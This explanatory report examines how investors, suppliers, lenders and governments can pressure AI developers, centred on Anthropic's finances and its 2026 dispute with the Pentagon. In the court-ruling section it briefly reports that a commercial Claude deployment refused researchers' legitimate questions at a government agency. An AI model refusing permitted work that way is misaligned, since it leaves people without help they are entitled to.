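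Critics of such rules have long feared that workers would use their seats to demand higher pay, and that investors would respond by putting less money into the company. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). They used an August 1994 legal change that ended the one-third requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the change were otherwise similar, so differences between them could show the effect of worker directors. The economists also checked that no similar gap appeared among limited liability companies of the same ages, which the change didn't affect.

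The study found that worker directors led companies to invest more, contrary to the critics' prediction, and to outsource less of their production. It didn't find that workers obtained a larger share of profits through higher pay, and it found no clear effect on profitability or the cost of borrowing. One possible explanation is that worker directors can see the accounts and push for investment that will keep workers' jobs secure.

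This is much better evidence than the history of a single company, but it doesn't answer most of the questions that matter for an AI developer. The companies were relatively small, and worker directors had only a third of the seats, so shareholders could outvote them on everything. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), a review, found that worker representation in Europe generally has small effects, and suggested this is partly because it gives workers little real power. The results therefore can't show what would happen if employees had a deciding vote, as they may at Anthropic.

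The economists also did not measure harm to people outside the company. Volkswagen's workers held half the seats on its supervisory board the whole time the company was cheating on emissions tests. There is no reason to think that the worker directors knew about the cheating, but their presence didn't prevent it. Employees at an AI developer could object to a dangerous launch more easily if they knew the test results and the people in charge could not punish them for objecting. German law forbids companies to penalize worker directors for doing their job, and that protection would be worth copying for employees who hold Class E stock.

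## How investors gain influence without votes

An investor who can't vote out a developer's directors can still penalize their decisions. If a developer holds back a finished model for six months, an investor who has promised more money may refuse to pay it, and one who also rents computing capacity to the developer may be slow to provide more. The threat of losing money or capacity is strongest when the loss would soon harm the developer and it couldn't find a replacement in time.

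### Contracts that need an investor's consent

Venture investors usually get preferred stock, which lets them veto certain company actions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Because investors can only refuse consent, these vetoes can halt a deal the same day but don't affect a company that carries on as before. The vetoes normally end when the company lists its shares, because the preferred stock converts to common stock, though consent rights in commercial contracts continue.

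Cloud companies have negotiated contractual rights with the AI developers they invest in. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained some rights to consultation and exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services.

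Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure in 2025. The talks took most of the year, and when they ended, Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

Microsoft's rights also hindered a smaller deal, OpenAI's plan to buy the coding software company Windsurf for about $3 billion. According to press reports, OpenAI didn't want Microsoft, which sells a competing product, to receive Windsurf's technology under their existing contract. The deal lapsed in July 2025, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive.

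### Money that arrives on conditions

OpenAI twice accepted investments with terms that depended on its restructuring. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that the investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the price if OpenAI did not change its structure and lift the cap on their returns within two years. A full refund would have exceeded OpenAI's 2024 loss, which press reports put at about $5 billion.

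SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a shorter deadline. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, the total would fall to $20 billion. That September, Weber and Renbarger (2025) wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that much of OpenAI's funding and valuation depended on the restructuring. OpenAI completed it on October 28, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

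The investors got uncapped returns, but the nonprofit kept control of the company. SoftBank paid anyway, so it either cared mainly about returns or thought that withdrawing would hurt its own stake. SoftBank's deadline probably also gave the two attorneys general more bargaining power, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if either of them delayed the restructuring in court for a few months.

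Some of Anthropic's funding depends on its growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement under which Anthropic could request up to $20 billion from Google through December 2030. Google can defer funding tied to Anthropic's revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A delayed launch could therefore cost Anthropic some of Google's funding as well as sales, although Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets before.

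The November listing made Anthropic less dependent on these promises. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner points out that Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion count towards sums they had already promised conditionally. Anthropic might therefore have received nearly half of the money from the private sale later anyway, but Google and AMD can no longer withhold it.

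### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology

Starting in 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for contractual rights instead of votes. For years Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Microsoft had an exclusive licence to its technology. A developer in this position would lose sales within days if its distributor stopped selling its models, and would need months or years to build or rent enough computing capacity elsewhere.

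The companies have loosened these terms three times. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. They rewrote the agreement again that October, and Microsoft (2026) announced a third set of changes in April 2026. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report on the April changes, states that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

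| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI ordered $250 billion more from Azure | Azure remains the main cloud partner |
| Sales through other clouds | Very limited | Some products, and US national security customers | All products, though new ones normally ship first on Azure |
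| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, and excluded AGI | Extended to 2032, including models after AGI | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The share continued until an expert panel verified AGI | 20% through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of AGI |

OpenAI can now sell through Microsoft's competitors and buy capacity from them, so Microsoft has less to withhold. Investors seem to have viewed the April terms as a loss for Microsoft, whose shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

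OpenAI also gave up its board's power to decide alone when the company had reached AGI, and therefore when Microsoft's rights to new technology would end. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that this decision has required an independent panel since October 2025. Microsoft's licence continues even if the panel agrees that OpenAI has reached AGI.

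A long licence makes it easier for an investor to walk away. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said his company had the people, the computing capacity and the rights to continue OpenAI's work without OpenAI. "We are below them, above them, around them," he told the journalist Kara Swisher. The October 2025 terms also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest, including for models meant only for internal use. Microsoft could therefore have a right to learn how OpenAI made a model even if OpenAI withheld that model from customers.

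### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock, mostly without votes, and supply much of its computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers and develop competing models. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, found that Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on nearly half of its sales. None of the three has exclusive rights, so customers who lost access to Claude through one cloud could buy it elsewhere, though switching might take time.

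Anthropic has promised these suppliers enormous sums. Its prospectus of November 2, 2026 put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of $900.9 billion from the filing eight days later. The largest contracts include:

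| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Five-year terms | Neither side, except after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
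| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | The same as for Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same as for Google, except that Anthropic can also cancel capacity Microsoft never delivers |

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the clearest way to hurt Anthropic quickly. It makes the competing Grok models and also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity, which Musk could take away by the middle of 2027. Anthropic expects to have all of this capacity in December 2026 and will then owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month. That is $9.3 billion over three months, compared with the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

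The long contracts protect Anthropic better, because a supplier that cut off promised capacity would be in breach. But Anthropic keeps growing and needs more capacity than it has ordered, and no supplier has to sell it more. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed. Rivalry may be the reason, but chips are also scarce and the cloud providers have other customers.

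A shortage of computing capacity starts to harm a developer within a few months. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 it had to rent $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts at much higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss. The shortage affects customers too. A survey cited by the analyst Patience found that usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

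The contracts also put pressure on Anthropic even when no supplier threatens it. Anthropic must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, so a long delay to a profitable model would reduce its revenue but not these bills. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027, or nearly $6 billion a month. The suppliers lose nothing under these contracts if Anthropic delays a model, so Anthropic's own finance staff have more reason to object than the suppliers do.

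### Lenders

Debt can give outsiders influence sooner than any other channel, because a borrower who breaks the loan's terms may have to repay early. Lenders can also take control of a company that has no other options, as MPower Financing's lenders did.

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent on Broadcom's equipment, through convertible notes. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports a normal interest rate of 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Each $1 billion of notes could become stock worth nearly $1.2 billion, at the expense of other shareholders. Conversion wouldn't give Broadcom control, because the founders' Class F share would still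 outvote it.

The greater danger is that the loan may become unavailable when Anthropic needs it. According to ServerNews' *Broadcom одолжит Anthropic до $42 млрд, чтобы та получила чипы Broadcom*, missed payments and some other events could make a large part of the lease payments due at once and restrict the use of Broadcom's credit to pay them. Google's conditional funding has a similar weakness, since it is easiest to get while revenue is growing. A company that relied on either could appear well funded but lose access to the money when its sales fell.

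### How long Anthropic's cash would last

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, according to The Tech Portal. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and private sale, which would bring the total to about $249 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the next 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a similar average for the five largest deals alone, $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

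The following estimates start from September 30, 2026 and make these assumptions:

- Revenue changes immediately and then stays constant. At the third quarter's pace, it would be about $68 billion a year.
- Costs other than computing are $20 billion a year. They were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, so this allows for some growth.
- Payments are spread evenly within each period, and Anthropic makes all of them, although it can end some contracts early.
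- Anthropic signs no new contracts, borrows nothing and sells no more shares.

| Annual revenue | Cash lasts without the November money | Cash lasts with it |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, no change | 31 months | 51 months |
| $51 billion, down a quarter | 25 months | 41 months |
| $34 billion, down a half | 21 months | 34 months |
| Nothing | 16 months | 26 months |

Anthropic's five largest customers provided roughly 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

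If revenue halved and investors refused to provide new money, Anthropic could still pay its bills until the summer of 2029, which is more than enough time to hold back a model for six months. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its spending around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he sees about a 90% chance that growth will be higher.

In practice, trouble would start long before the cash ran out, because lenders and staff would react to falling revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Anthropic would also have to stop ordering capacity while its competitors kept buying. It could survive several years without new investors, but probably not as a leading developer. If revenue stopped growing but didn't fall, the cash would run out around the end of 2030, with almost $450 billion of commitments still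 to come.

### The share price and staff pay

Investors can affect a listed company's staff by selling its stock. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic has 1.77 billion outstanding stock options, which give their holders the right to buy shares at a fixed price. A $10 fall in the share price would reduce the options' value by up to $17.7 billion.

A company's share price can fall in a day, but employees take longer to leave. An employee whose options have lost value may still have more to gain by staying than by starting again elsewhere, and the company can give new employees options at the lower price. The risk of departures is greatest when competitors' shares are rising while the company's fall. OpenAI's staff faced a more sudden loss during the 2023 crisis.

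Large shareholders can't easily gain influence by threatening to sell yet. Those with more than 0.5% of Anthropic's stock have agreed to restrictions on selling for up to 365 days after the listing, The Tech Portal reports, although some shares can be sold sooner. Ordinary public investors can sell at any time, but thousands of them acting separately can't demand that the company release a particular model. They influence release decisions mainly because executives guess how the market will react.

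### Money from Gulf governments

A sovereign wealth fund invests a government's money, so it may refuse to invest to serve that government's foreign policy as well as its financial interests. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabian money on national security grounds, CNBC reported. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest part of the stake for about $500 million.

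Amodei changed course in July 2025, telling staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that at least $100 billion was available in the Middle East and thought it would be much harder for Anthropic to remain a leading developer without it. He accepted that taking the investment would probably enrich authoritarian rulers.

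According to the memo, Amodei wanted purely financial investments with a narrow scope, but he expected that the prospect of money in later rounds would give these investors "some soft power" and make their requests harder to resist. He was particularly worried about pressure to build large data centres in the region, which he considered a security risk. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and then refuse them. This plan works only while the company can do without the next payment.

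Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. In February 2026 Anthropic raised another $30 billion. AllMind reports that GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, led the round with the investment firm Coatue. MGX, a state-backed technology fund in Abu Dhabi, was among the co-leads. Nothing public shows that any of these funds has demanded a change in Anthropic's policies. The November listing reduced their potential influence, since it raised more in a few days than Amodei had hoped to raise in the whole region.

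MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, invested in OpenAI's 2024 funding round and is one of the funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. In May 2025 OpenAI also announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati technology company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, so a dispute with him could affect both OpenAI's funding and its computing capacity.

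### What holds suppliers back

Suppliers that own stock in a developer lose money if they damage the developer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its Anthropic stake at $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. If a dispute reduced the value of the stake by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, or more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments.

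Broadcom could lose even more if Anthropic failed. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the equipment sold for too little to repay the lenders, Broadcom would have to cover part of their loss, up to about $43 billion.

Anthropic's most important suppliers, though, are not the ones that depend most on its business. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic as a share of that supplier's revenue. It was about 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX, but only 4.1% for Google's parent company, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. At Nscale, a small cloud provider, the contract was worth about 23 times current revenue. Nscale is in a weak position to threaten Anthropic, but it may also fail to deliver. Patience notes that up to $44.6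 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing it hasn't yet found, and that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, another small provider, after Lambda missed a deadline.

Having several suppliers weakens the threats any one of them can make, particularly because Anthropic has built software that can move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Anthropic is also leasing more equipment directly, so that it relies less on cloud companies that compete with it. But some of its suppliers are connected. The equipment it leases through Broadcom runs on Google's chips, which Broadcom helps to design, so Anthropic would still depend on Google if it left Google's cloud. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

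Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has pressured Anthropic. But a supplier would seldom need to threaten Anthropic openly. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told investors its business could suffer if others "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its computing capacity. Executives who know this may avoid offending a supplier without being asked, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

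## How governments apply pressure, and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A government can do more damage to a developer than a supplier can, while giving up less. A supplier usually has to forgo revenue or break a contract. A government can stop buying from the developer, tell its contractors to stop buying, refuse permits and open investigations, all without owning a share. At a meeting in February 2026, the US government threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a danger to national security or to take its technology on the grounds that national security required it.

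### The US government's means

Each power in this table binds the company no matter who votes its shares, so ownership structure can't block any of them. It can affect who decides whether to resist and how long they can keep resisting.

| Means | Legal basis | What the government can do | What ownership can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending contracts | Procurement rules, which usually let agencies end a contract at their convenience | Withdraw its own business | Whether the owners mind losing the revenue |
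| Supply-chain-risk designation | Two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Also keep the product out of its contractors' government work | Who can decide to sue, or to settle |
| Defense Production Act | A statute of 1950 | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | Who risks prosecution by refusing |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Refuse licences to ship chips or technology abroad | Very little |
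| Investigations | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act and similar laws | Demand documents and testimony, then sue | How many officials have jurisdiction, since a charity also answers to attorneys general |
| Informal threats | None | Hint at any of the above | Whom officials need to persuade |

The Defense Production Act clearly lets the government require a company to fill its orders before other customers' orders. Wilfully refusing an order under the act carries a penalty of up to a year in prison. It is much less clear that the government could use the act to rewrite a product's terms of use, or to make a developer retrain a model to refuse fewer requests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act but didn't invoke it, so no court had to decide the question.

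Export licences give the US government something to bargain with. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. AI developers need similar permission to use American chips in data centres in some countries, as OpenAI does for its planned site in Abu Dhabi.

Officials can threaten companies informally without a statute, but the First Amendment limits such threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their advocacy. A developer that relies on this rule has to show a court what the officials intended, and may lose customers while it waits for a ruling.

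### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

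Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. The department was allowed to use Anthropic's models for offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms, because it couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

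In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to add similar language to all its contracts for buying AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The emails were polite, but the press had begun to cover the disagreement. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for firm limits on both uses in democracies.

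### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The California court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

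Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help.

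About an hour later Hegseth went much further, announcing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Taken literally, his order would have made them stop renting computing capacity to Anthropic and stop selling Claude, even though each had strong commercial reasons to continue.

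The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower and concerned the department's own systems. The three cloud companies said that week that they would keep offering Claude to customers for other work. But agencies had already acted on Trump's order. The Treasury and the State Department were among those that dropped Claude within days.

The department's stated reasons fit poorly with its actions. On March 2, Michael signed a four-page memo that called Anthropic a "hostile" party and an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

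### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and companies must challenge designations under each law in a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9 and has won one but is losing the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
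| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Executive agencies generally |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation, March 26 | Left the designation in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that § 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It said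 instead that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's April order, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker were enough to justify the label.

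Those two judges formed the majority in September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear wording in the government's favour. They relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California court had treated similar evidence as weak. The refusals it considered came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix them. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

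The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under FASCSA without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the government excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and that its advocacy played no part. If that is right, free-speech law offers little help to a developer that simply refuses a government's terms. Anthropic's central argument in its October 13 request for a rehearing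 was that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for turning down the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has, since 2018, reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

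A government with several overlapping powers can lose in court and still get much of what it wants, as Anthropic's partial victory shows. As of December 2026, the California injunction still stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order and Hegseth from enforcing his wider ban. But the FASCSA designation still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts, and Mondaq says contractors must remove Claude if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved.

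The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The shares closed down 8.5% that day, but they were already falling when he spoke.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Pentagon could take away at most $100 million a year by ending the contract. That was about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, which was running at about $14 billion a year. At the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, it would be 0.15%.

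The designation threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth, because it affected other customers. Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion, the lowest figure that fits those words, would be 20 times the contract's maximum yearly value and 14% of a year's revenue at February's pace.

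The government didn't rebut these estimates, but nobody can check them, because Lin's injunction came before most of the predicted losses. The court's record of actual harm is more modest. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched from Claude to a competing model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera, notes that Anthropic still claims to have missed out on billions in business. Its revenue nonetheless grew almost fivefold between February and the third quarter. The government's pressure clearly didn't cripple the company, though its revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

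In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered government agencies access to it. News reports cited in the California case said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Amodei held talks at the White House on April 17, less than two months after Trump had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Officials' desire to use Mythos may have protected Anthropic more than anything else during those months.

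### What investors, rivals and staff did

Reuters reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were urging its leaders to calm the dispute. They had reason to, since the designation was worrying the company's customers. But the investors who acted in public took Anthropic's side. Microsoft, which owns Anthropic stock and sells to the Pentagon, asked the California court to pause the designation. In Washington, a group that included the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief supporting the company. Many in that group invest with a social mission, so they aren't typical shareholders.

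Anthropic's competitors conceded more to the Pentagon. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement hours after Trump's order. It accepted all lawful purposes but said the contract still contained limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 8 statement in which OpenAI said its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

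These limits look much like the two that Anthropic insisted on, but they differ in who interprets them. The contract language that OpenAI published tied the limit on weapons to the law and the department's own policy, which leaves more of the judgement with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though his view should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI had just taken his customer. The Pentagon had an alternative supplier within hours, which made Anthropic's refusal less disruptive to the military and less effective at preventing the uses Anthropic objected to.

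Before the deadline, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the same demands. It warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. In March, employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and 38 people from the AI industry told the California court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI's dangers.

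Staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. That was an easier case because the contract was small and the government did not retaliate. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

### What part governance played

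Anthropic's refusal is hard to credit to its ownership structure, because much of that structure didn't exist yet. The founders' Class F share came only with the November listing, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust was still filling its board seats in April 2026. No public evidence shows that a director, trustee or large shareholder tried to overrule Amodei, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether the structure would have protected him from such an attempt.

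Anthropic's governance limited its investors' options. They elected only one of the company's directors, so if they had wanted Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms, they would have had to persuade him or threaten to withhold money. In an ordinary startup, they could have ordered him to sign. They might have chosen not to, since Anthropic's reputation for caution also had commercial value, but Amodei would have needed their support to refuse.

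Leaders' convictions explain how companies responded to the Pentagon better than control structures do. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all have arrangements that limit outside investors' control over their leaders, yet OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard and Anthropic refused it. Three companies are too few to prove much, and they also differed in their products and their relations with the administration, but insulation from investors evidently doesn't determine how a company responds to a government.

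Anthropic could withstand the financial consequences of refusing the Pentagon because it depended little on government money. Palantir's founders have almost half of its votes, so investors would struggle to make them accept or reject a military contract. But government customers provided about 55% of Palantir's revenue in 2024. Whatever the company's charter allowed, a Palantir chief executive who defied the Pentagon as Amodei did would put most of the business at risk.

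The financial harm from Anthropic's refusal then depended on the courts. Trump's and Hegseth's orders were in force for less than four weeks before Judge Lin blocked them. If she had waited until her final ruling in August, contractors would have had six months to replace Claude, and many would probably not have come back. Voting control and cash can keep a company going during a lawsuit, and Anthropic had plenty of cash. A poorer company with the same charter might have had to settle.

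### Whether concentrated control is easier to pressure

If one person controls a company, officials know whom to pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, wrote to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024 that senior Biden administration officials, including at the White House, had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" in 2021 to remove some posts about COVID-19. Meta changed how it enforced its rules. Zuckerberg said the decisions were Meta's own, but that the pressure was wrong and he regretted not being more outspoken about it.

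No investor could have forced Zuckerberg to give in, so his letter is good evidence that voting control doesn't make a company resist a government. Meta needed other things from the White House. In emails the committee obtained, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, advised against fighting over the posts because the company had bigger matters to settle with the administration, such as data transfers from Europe.

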